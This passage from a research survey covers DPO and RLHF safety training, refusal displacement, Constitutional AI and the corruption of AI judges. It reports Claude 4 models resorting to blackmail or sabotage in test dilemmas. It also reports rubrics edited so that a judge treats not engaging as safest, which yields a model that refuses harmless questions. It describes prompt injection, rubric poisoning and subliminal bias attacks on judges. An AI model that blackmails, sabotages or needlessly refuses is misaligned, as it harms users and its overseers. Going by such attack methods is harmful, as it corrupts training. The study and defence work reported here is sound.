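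| Refusal rate on the training requests | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Refusals fell by similar amounts on the remaining requests. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the training data contained only harmful requests and was meant only to teach refusal. Nobody tampered with the labels either. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so most of the data taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never". Training only on the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on the pairs with none.

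It is harder to predict which answers gain the lost probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which DPO moves probability from nearly every answer to the one the model already favours. If that answer is a good refusal, displacement may do no harm. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where the answers that gain probability are often about as good as the chosen one.

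### Why both probabilities move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint movement with the two gradients themselves. Write g_c for ∇log π(chosen) and g_r for ∇log π(rejected). After one small DPO step,

change in log π(chosen) ≈ C (|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C (g_c · g_r − |g_r|²)

where C is the step size times β times the weight w. The inner product g_c · g_r appears in both lines, and the researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement. If it is smaller than both squared lengths, the chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls, as intended. Take instead squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. The chosen answer then changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, in units of C. Both fall, and the gap still grows by 3.

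If the chosen answer has the longer gradient instead, both answers become more likely. In safety training, the harmful answer in a pair can therefore become more likely even as the loss improves. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often had the longer gradient, which made both answers less likely. This happened when they used DPO to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a dataset of summaries.

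Shared wording makes the inner product larger. To test this, the small model GPT-2 was trained to label the sentiment of short messages, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the opposite label as the rejected one. When the answers were single words, the chosen one became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words after the label, the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further as the shared ending got longer. The gradients for the contrasting words pointed in opposite directions, but those for the shared words were nearly parallel and outweighed them. Two refusals tend to share many stock phrases, so training on such a pair is likely to have the same problem.

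The two analyses partly disagree. Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen answer's probability rises when both answers are single tokens, but Razin and colleagues saw it fall in that case. However, the proof assumes that only the last layer is trained and the hidden embeddings stay fixed, while Razin and colleagues attribute displacement largely to changes in those embeddings. They also found that edit distance barely predicts displacement, which suggests that overlap in wording is only part of the cause.

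### A near-perfect margin and no refusals

DPO can also fail when the chosen answer does become more likely. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse. The second attempt used an earlier generation of the model, and each training pair contained a good refusal and a harmful answer that the model had actually given. After 153 steps at β = 0.1, the policy ranked nearly every training pair correctly, with an average gap of 1.03 between the implicit rewards. But it refused none of 16 harmful requests outside its training set, and its answers to the training requests hadn't changed either.

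The training log helps explain this. The chosen refusals had an average implicit reward of +0.85. Dividing by β gives a log ratio of 8.5, so a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times more likely. But a refusal that started at one in a trillion would still have a probability of only one in 200 million. The harmful answers had an average implicit reward of about −0.18, so they had become only about six times less likely.

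Menezes and colleagues conclude that the margin compares two fixed texts, whereas the first tokens of a freely generated answer set its direction. If those tokens still lead towards compliance, the model never reaches the refusal. The test used only 16 requests, and zero refusals would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 20%. Even so, a developer who watched only the training metrics would have thought the run had succeeded.

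Supervised fine-tuning worked where DPO hadn't. The researchers trained the second-generation model directly on 1,539 refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data. It refused 97% of 218 new harmful requests, up from 1–3%, and wrongly refused 9% of 184 harmless ones. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the refusal itself, not just its probability relative to another answer.

### Choosing better pairs

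Developers can reduce displacement by removing pairs of similar answers, which cause much of it. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They adjusted for length because the plain score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer. After training on the remaining pairs, the models refused more often than before. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss to directly raise the chosen answer's probability also prevented the drop in refusals, but it increased them less than filtering did.

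Throwing away at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback, and near-identical pairs can contain useful information. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps these pairs but doesn't apply the DPO loss to them. Its method makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the yes-or-no results into an update. Because it checks the two answers separately, a change that makes both less likely doesn't count as progress. The method improved win rates on several model families, and the likelihoods of individual pairs suggested less displacement. These results measure general answer quality, so the method's effect on refusals remains untested.

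It also matters who writes the refusals. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares refusals written by people with refusals that a small language model wrote itself, guided by a system prompt. The human-written refusals had low probability under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too much and forget other skills. These side effects did not appear with the model's own refusals. Razin and colleagues got good refusal rates with answers written by other models, but they measured refusals of harmful requests, which wouldn't reveal excessive refusal. The Manacá run shows that training on pairs of a model's own answers doesn't always succeed.

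### Changing the loss

Yuan and colleagues' equations suggest repairing this by weighting the push on each answer by the length of the other answer's gradient. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, the lengths are 2 and 3, so the chosen answer's push gets a weight of 3 and the rejected answer's a weight of 2. The chosen answer now changes by 3 × 4 − 2 × 5 = +2 and the rejected one by 3 × 5 − 2 × 9 = −3. For a small step on a single pair, this always gives the right signs unless the two gradients are exactly parallel. But it doesn't guarantee the right signs when training on thousands of pairs that all change the same model parameters.

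Other proposals reduce how strongly training lowers the rejected answer's probability, or restore a constraint that DPO lost. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) does the former, adjusting the reduction according to how likely the model currently is to give each of the two answers. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) traces the missing constraint to a simplified penalty in DPO's loss. The full penalty also covers answers that appear in no pair, which stops the probabilities of the labelled answers from drifting arbitrarily. Computing it exactly would mean going through every possible answer, so the method approximates it.

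Suan, the method of Cherednichenko and Klypa, adds a penalty whenever either answer's probability moves away from the reference model, whether up or down:

loss = −log σ(log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) + τ) + β Σ log cosh(½ log(π(y) / π_ref(y)))

The sum runs over the two answers, τ is a margin, and log cosh is zero at zero and grows in both directions. With β and τ both set to 1, the RLHF optimum in the table of four policies has a loss of 0.14, and the mostly harmful policy with the same gap has a loss of 0.42. DPO gives both a loss of 0.31. However, the example favors Suan because there are only three possible answers, so holding two steady also fixes the third. A real model has countless possible answers, and the penalty doesn't determine which of the others should gain probability.

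Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned eight base models and then trained them on a public safety dataset. Averaged over the models, Suan prevented harmful answers almost as well as DPO, with fewer needless refusals and better general answers. They tracked the likelihood of the chosen answers on Gemma 2, and it dropped sharply under DPO but not under Suan. They tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, which probably favored Suan somewhat. They leave jailbreaks to future work.

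The same likelihood drop appeared under SafeDPO, a variant that uses a safety label for each answer. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. It also discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe and adds a safety margin to the loss. Discarding those pairs removes one kind of similar pair, but SafeDPO still trains on pairs in which both answers are safe, such as two refusals.

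Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, generalise SafeDPO into a family of losses that weight the pairs differently. On models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, their version produced safer and more helpful answers than SafeDPO. But the direction of each update is still g_c − g_r, as in DPO, so reweighting the pairs doesn't change the entanglement within each pair. They didn't test jailbreaks either.

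Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced B-DPO in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*. The method estimates how strongly the model associates each answer with the prompt and weakens the training signal for the answer with the stronger association. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models and measured the share of safe answers to plain harmful requests and to two attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG automatically searches for text to append to a request, while PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

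| Share of safe answers | Plain requests | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 before training | 81% | 97% | 58% |
| Qwen2 with DPO | 84% | 94% | 76% |
| Qwen2 with B-DPO | 92% | 99% | 80% |
| Mistral before training | 47% | 77% | 32% |
| Mistral with DPO | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| Mistral with B-DPO | 73% | 82% | 80% |

Ordinary DPO made both of these models safer on plain requests and against PAIR but less safe against GCG. It made the third model, Vicuna, safer on all three. B-DPO beat DPO in every column, though some of the leads are tiny. PAIR used 50 requests, so the difference between 76% and 80% on Qwen2 is two requests. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the models refused harmless requests, so the gains could partly come from models becoming more likely to refuse any request. They also don't report what happened to the likelihood of the chosen answers, so the results don't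 establish that B-DPO reduces displacement.

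## How RLAIF replaces human judges, and how AI judges can be corrupted

In RLAIF, an AI judge takes over the labelling from people, so one model following one set of written instructions can decide every label.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a model to decline harmful requests without human labels marking harmful answers. Human guidance on harm came from a "constitution" of short written principles, 16 for each of the method's two stages, and a few worked examples. They still used human labels to train the model to be helpful.

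The first stage is supervised. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which went along with most requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model wrote the rest. Each prompt then went through four steps:

1. The model answers. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
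2. An instruction based on a randomly chosen principle asks the model what is harmful about its answer. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. A second instruction asks the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against the idea.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until it has written four revisions.

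The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques mattered less. Many were inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when told to revise without writing a critique first.

The second stage is RLAIF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate judge sees the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. The probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" become the label, so a label can be 70–30 instead of a plain win. Writing p for the judge's probability for A, and Δ for r(A) − r(B), the reward model's loss on the pair is

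loss = −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)

This is lowest when σ(Δ) equals p, which means a reward gap of 0.85 for a 70% label and 4.6 for a 99% label.

Letting the judge reason step by step made it more accurate on difficult comparisons. But the judge usually named a winner in its reasoning, which pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the score gap implied by any label at 0.41. The limit weakens a label without changing which answer wins, so it wouldn't correct a biased judge.

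The researchers trained one reward model on the 182,831 AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF. Crowdworkers who chatted with the resulting 52-billion-parameter models found the Constitutional AI models less harmful than similarly helpful RLHF models. The Constitutional AI models also almost never gave stock refusals.

Some of this advantage probably came from a change in instructions. The researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The people who labelled the earlier harmlessness data had no such instruction, and the RLHF model learned evasiveness from their choices. The result shows that written principles can teach a model to refuse well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones.

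Training for too long also produced a familiar kind of overoptimisation, in which models scolded users or added stock reassurances that they were "valued and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help and required no new human labels.

### AI labels compared with human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) made a more direct comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained reward models on the same pairs, using either the original human labels or labels from PaLM 2 Large, then used these reward models to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the results.

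| | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the fine-tuned model's | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. The fine-tuned model's harmless rate was 64%. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

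Their judges, especially the smaller ones, were sensitive to the order of the answers, so the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a judge gives an answer a 90% probability of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is 65%. Averaging removes a judge's preference for a position but not for some feature of the answer itself.

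Another version of RLAIF leaves out the reward model. The judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Evaluators preferred this version to the fine-tuned model 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful dialogue. It avoids using a reward model trained on outdated answers, but the policy then optimises against the judge itself, including its mistakes.

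*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) suggests that many of the gains from AI feedback may simply have come from making up for weak examples in supervised fine-tuning. In popular open datasets of the time, GPT-3.5 had written the answers used for fine-tuning, while the stronger GPT-4 judged the pairs.

To test this, they fine-tuned several open models on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then used DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest. This usually raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the labels, the preference stage added little or nothing. Using Claude in both roles gave similar results.

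Sharma and colleagues explain that a judge can only choose among the answers it is given. If a weak model wrote most of them, the best available answer may still be worse than one the judge would have written. In their simulation of 100 possible answers, imitating a teacher at around the 80th percentile beat preference training on samples from a student at around the 40th.

One of Lee and colleagues' experiments suggests that a stronger judge isn't always necessary. In helpful dialogue, training improved the policy even though the judge was the same model the policy started from. Sharma and colleagues measured only instruction following, and they warned against applying their conclusion to human feedback, since people find it easier to compare good answers than to write them. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

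### Constitutions and rubrics in recent training

According to Lambert, developers now also use AI judges to score answers against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. These scores serve as rewards for reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer, so the rubric's wording helps determine the reward.

Recent work from Anthropic suggests that a constitution can be more useful for writing answers than for filtering them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a fix for Claude 4, which sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. The paper attributes much of this behavior to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, whereas the dilemmas had the model acting with tools.

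The researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas and had an AI judge keep those in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on these only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, worked even worse. The researchers think this model was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such situations. They got the rate down to about 3% by adding instructions about ethics while generating the answers, then removing those instructions before training. The resulting answers showed the model declining to misbehave and explained why.

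In the most efficient dataset, users described their own ethical problems and asked for advice, and the AI faced no dilemmas itself. Claude drafted a reply, then reviewed it against the relevant part of its constitution and rewrote it. Three million tokens of this data matched the results of 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. Leaving out the final rewrite raised the misbehaviour rate from about 1% to 19%.

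This process is much closer to the first stage of Constitutional AI than to RLAIF. Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, though the researchers report similar effects from using the same prompts in reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues caution that these methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards, and that developers still need a way to keep rewards consistent with the constitution.

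Training documents can also change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a written description of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them identically. Models could end up with different values depending on which spec the documents discussed. An attacker who altered such documents might therefore change a model's values without altering any preference labels.

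### What changes when one judge labels everything

Even a small bias matters when every label shares it. Suppose a judge scores answers correctly except that it adds a bonus of 0.2 to any answer recommending a particular brand. It picks the branded answer over an otherwise equal one σ(0.2), or 55%, of the time. A reward model trained on enough of these labels learns the bonus too. Under the optimal policy for that reward model, the odds of the branded answer rise by a factor of exp(0.2/β). At β = 0.1 that is 7.4, so a policy that had chosen each answer half the time would choose the branded one 88% of the time. Training often stops well short of this optimum. More labels from the same judge would not correct the bias, because they would only make the reward model learn the bonus more accurately.

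A check of the judge's overall accuracy could easily miss the bonus for mentioning the brand, because the bonus has no effect when both answers mention the brand or neither does. It also rarely changes the result when one answer is much better.

An attacker can tamper with the judge itself or plant text in the answers it compares. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, includes a prompt injection attack of the second kind, which makes a judge select the attacker's answer. Someone who contributes answers to a public dataset could try this without access to the judge.

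### Rubric edits that pass the benchmark

Developers often revise a judge's rubric, then check that the judge still agrees with human labels on a benchmark. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker could pass this check and still distort the judge's choices elsewhere. The attacker could change only the rubric's wording, and had small labelled samples from both the benchmark and the target domain, where the attacker wanted the judge to fail. The attack used an automated search for natural-sounding rubrics that kept accuracy up on the benchmark while lowering it on the target domain.

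The table gives the accuracy of the main judge, Qwen3-14B, on examples that the search hadn't used. Guessing would get 50%.

| Benchmark and target | Benchmark, original → edited rubric | Target, original → edited rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
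| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

In the third row, the edited rubric made the judge little better than chance on the target while its benchmark score improved. The same rubric also misled two judges that the search hadn't used. On that target, Gemma 3 27B fell from 82.2% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 73.1% to 54.3%.

Reading the rubrics might not have exposed the attack either. In blind comparisons, both human reviewers and language models tended to prefer the edited versions to the originals. Some edits could pass for ordinary editorial decisions. One edited helpfulness rubric put more weight on brevity, and one edited harmlessness rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice.

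Some of the damage can happen without an attacker. Rewriting the rubric with no feedback on its performance lowered target accuracy on Ultra-Real from 61.9% to 57.2%, about half the drop that the attack caused. Optimising for the benchmark alone lowered target accuracy slightly on Ultra-Real but raised it on SafeRLHF-RMB. The attack differs in that the attacker chooses the direction of the error.

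Ding and colleagues then used DPO to train models on labels made with either the original or the edited rubric. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of Llama 3 8B models that differed only in the rubric used to label their training data. When training and testing both used target data, the model trained with the edited rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on helpfulness and 41.7% on harmlessness, where 50% would mean no difference.

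The harmlessness model got worse even when the researchers trained and tested it only on benchmark data, where the judge had passed its check, and it won 33.7% of comparisons. Ding and colleagues explain that the check covers a fixed set of comparisons, while training depends on the judge's choices across a different set of answers. But a lower win rate on harmlessness doesn't necessarily mean more dangerous answers. In the paper's example, the model trained with the edited rubric refused harmless questions.

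The researchers tested three countermeasures:

- **Correct examples in the judge's prompt** made little difference. The drop on SafeRLHF-RMB went from 27.9 to 25.3 percentage points, and the one on Ultra-Creative grew slightly.
- **A majority vote of three judges** reduced the drops by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. All three judges followed the same rubric, so they tended to make the same mistakes.
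- **A second benchmark** cut the drop on Ultra-Real from 9.5 to 4.3 points and the one on Anthropic-SafeRLHF from 7.1 to 4.8. On SafeRLHF-RMB it made no difference at all.

The attacker needed some labelled examples from the target domain and permission to edit the rubric. A developer could check the judge on examples from the same domain, but would have to know which domain to check. Ding and colleagues recommend testing across more domains, measuring how sensitive judgments are to wording, and auditing individual cases. They haven't tested how well these steps would stop the attack.

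### Preferences hidden in a judge's weights or prompt

A judge can also acquire a bias during its own training, and reading the rubric would not reveal it. Some recent experiments used deliberately trivial biases to test what such a judge can pass on. They build on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. A model fine-tuned on number sequences written by another model can pick up that model's favourite animal, even though the numbers have no apparent connection to animals.

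Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone could do this. A neutral student model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A copy of the same model acted as judge, with an instruction saying that it loved a certain animal. The judge gave each sequence the score

score = log P(sequence | loves the animal) − log P(sequence | neutral instruction)

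The researchers used the highest-scoring sequence as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer. They used DPO to train one student on these pairs and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped, then asked both to pick a favourite animal in 50 multiple-choice questions. The first student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the second did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. The effect was clear for cats and lions but absent or very weak for pandas.

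Subtracting the neutral score isolates the hidden preference, so this setup is closer to deliberate sabotage than to an ordinary judge with an accidental bias. When an ordinary judge simply chose between two sequences, the results changed a lot:

| Judge choosing between two sequences | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias from an instruction only | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Bias from fine-tuning only | 0% | 58% | 70% |
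| Both | 2% | 84% | 62% |

These figures use the same measure as before, so a value below 50% means that the student moved away from the judge's favourite. Fine-tuning the judge produced some transfer for lions and pandas, but the effect was almost completely reversed for cats. In the main setup, a second round of DPO also weakened the effect for all three animals, while repeated supervised fine-tuning strengthened it.

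Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same kind of transfer in GRPO. Llama and Qwen students with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, made to prefer one animal by either an instruction or fine-tuning on 400 examples. The reward for each list was the log-likelihood the judge gave it. To separate the effect of the judge's preference from the other effects of training, Kim and Choi paired each run with another whose judge preferred a different animal.

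They designed 48 setups and dropped two because the students produced too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved detectably towards the judge's animal, at a false discovery rate of 5%. Eight of these used fine-tuned judges. The shifts were small, and the largest changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 18% between paired runs. The animals that students named in sampled answers shifted in only two setups, too few to rule out chance.

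To find the cause, the researchers split each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the difference between them. They tried removing the difference in two setups, and in both this eliminated the transfer, even though the policy moved just as far overall. Replacing the scores with ranks had no detectable effect, so the order of the answers was enough to transfer the preference.

For a small GRPO step, the student's preference changes by approximately

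step size × Σ A(y) k(y)

where A(y) is the advantage of list y and k(y) measures how far making that list more likely also moves the student towards the animal. Transfer therefore requires the judge to favour lists with high values of k. The judges favoured made-up words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each had a slight preference for larger or smaller numbers.

The values of k depend on the student, which may explain why the choice of judge mattered so much. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any of the 46 setups when the judge came from the other model family. They also found none in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges, even though some of those judges came from the student's own family. The scores from these judges still showed an animal preference but favoured different lists. Using a judge unrelated to the policy may therefore offer some protection against this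 accidental transfer. It wouldn't help against a judge that openly favours bad answers, as the rubric attack on several model families shows.

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told that they loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, using 40 pairs of runs in each of twelve setups. By the end of training, the student had moved detectably towards the judge's trait in four setups and away from it in two. In three setups, all with Qwen, the student's choices on questions about its own manner shifted towards the trait by up to one percentage point. The evidence for practical harm is quite thin so far, because the students were tiny and trained on meaningless strings, and the judges scored likelihood, whereas those in Constitutional AI gave verdicts on quality.

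The researchers propose checking a judge before training by scoring a sample of the student's answers. The check measures whether a trait affects the judge's scores, and whether the answers the judge favours would push the student towards that trait. In the experiments on manner, the three setups with the weakest alignment between these two effects showed no transfer. The other nine all started out in the predicted direction, but two later reversed. The check also can't reveal a preference for a trait that the developer didn't think to test.

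## When RLHF and DPO produce the same model, and when they do not

On paper, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy, the π* of the earlier sections. Both methods reach it if four conditions hold:

- People's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.
- The data include enough comparisons of every answer that matters.
- The reward model can represent the true rewards, and the policy can represent π*.
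- Training continues until it finds the optimum.

RLHF and DPO can also produce the same bad policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two methods have the same solutions with any amount of data, provided that the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, the policy can represent the solution, and training is exact. The reward model then learns whatever DPO would have learned, including any mistakes.

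### Preferences with no consistent ranking

Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

If the data contain each pair in the cycle equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. RLHF and DPO both rely on this model of the raters, so both would leave the reference model unchanged, even though every rater had clear preferences. Swamy and colleagues note that pooling labels from people with different views often produces such cycles.

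### Answers missing from the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain part of the difference between RLHF and DPO by coverage, meaning how well the answers in the data represent those that a trained policy might give. They assume that the reference model wrote the answers in the data, and measure coverage by the largest value, over all answers y, of

π(y) / π_ref(y)

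Call this C, and let ε be the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. Song and colleagues prove that the policy falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to C√ε. For DPO, C has to hold for every possible policy. Some policy might always give an answer that the reference model gives once in 10^50 tries, so C would be at least 10^50 and the guarantee would be worthless. For RLHF, C only has to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. C can still be large, but never larger than for DPO.

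RLHF stays within that distance because it samples the policy's own answers and measures the divergence on them. The reference model pays no KL penalty, so the best policy must do at least as well as the reference model after paying its own. If all rewards lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can gain at most 2R, so

KL(policy, reference) ≤ 2R / β

DPO does not limit the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, even when its implicit rewards are nearly right. Suppose the reference model gives two answers half the time each, and both deserve a reward of 0. The best policy is then the reference model itself. At β = 1, a DPO policy with an implicit reward of −0.1 for both answers has the correct gap of zero between them, so its loss is as low as possible. But it gives each answer only 45% of the time, which leaves almost 10% for a third answer. If the reference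 model never gives that answer, the KL divergence is infinite. Real language models give every answer some probability, but even if the reference model gave the third answer one time in a million, the divergence would be about 1.

The bound on RLHF's divergence doesn't stop the policy from exploiting answers that the reward model overrates. DPO's behaviour outside the data isn't always harmful. Song and colleagues show that if the model generalises well, DPO can raise the probability of a good answer that was missing from the data while lowering the probability of both answers in the training pairs.

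To test how much the missing KL penalty matters, they added one to DPO. The resulting method, HyPO, trains on the same fixed pairs but also samples unlabelled answers from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence. They trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
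|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rates were still lower than those earlier work reported for PPO, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of the gap.

A bad reference model can defeat both methods. For a chosen and a rejected answer, the formula for π* gives

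log(π*(chosen) / π*(rejected)) = log(π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected)) + (r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β

If the reference model gives the rejected answer 99 times as often as the chosen one, RLHF with a reward gap of 2 in favour of the chosen answer and β = 1 only cuts this to about 13 times as often. If the labels fit Bradley–Terry exactly, DPO's loss is lowest at the same ratio, so both methods would still give the rejected answer more often than the chosen one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore seem to go too far in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* when they argue that the two methods stop being equivalent in such cases. But they are right that a falling DPO loss doesn't show that the model has come to prefer the chosen answer. A smaller β would move both methods further toward the chosen answer.

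### Models that can't represent the best policy

A language model can't set the probability of each answer separately, because all its answers depend on the same weights. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO fail even with unlimited, correctly labelled data and a reference model that gives every answer equally often.

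Their example has three answers with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^−θ, e^θ and 1. Raising θ therefore makes the second-best answer more likely and the best one less likely. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the second-best answer and the worst. People prefer the second-best, so DPO raises θ, and the best answer loses probability as a side effect. At β = 1, the results are:

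| | Best answer | Second-best | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO | 9% | 67% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF | 66% | 9% | 25% | 2.42 |

RLHF uses the same limited policy here, but its reward model has a separate score for each answer. With unlimited data, even rare comparisons are enough to learn all three scores, and reinforcement learning then finds the best value of θ. DPO would also lower θ if the data contained all three pairs equally often. In principle, someone who controls which answers people compare could therefore steer a DPO model without falsifying any labels.

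A limited reward model causes the opposite problem. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method should do better with unlimited data and exact training:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent π*** | Both reach π* | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

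They checked this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a public safety dataset and an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing half of its layers, and limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the limited policy and the perfect reward model, and DPO did better with the limited reward model. These runs used online DPO, which trains on fresh answers from the policy.

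The table helps explain why early comparisons disagreed. DPO beat PPO on some tasks in the original DPO paper, but Shi and colleagues point out that the reward model used there was rather weak. Later studies that gave PPO a good reward model found the reverse.

### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

Training on the policy's own answers usually works better than training only on a fixed set of preference pairs, even though sampling new answers adds no information about what people prefer. The reward model's scores for those answers come from the original labels, and developers often build the reward model from the same network as the policy and train it on the same pairs.

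Swamy and colleagues studied this on the same summarisation task, again with Pythia models. They used the DPO loss for both offline and online training, so that differences between DPO and PPO could not explain any difference in results. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, a reward model trained on those pairs ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became the chosen and rejected answers. Both versions started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of training steps.

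The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the data. A round of online training also improved a model already trained with offline DPO, without new human labels.

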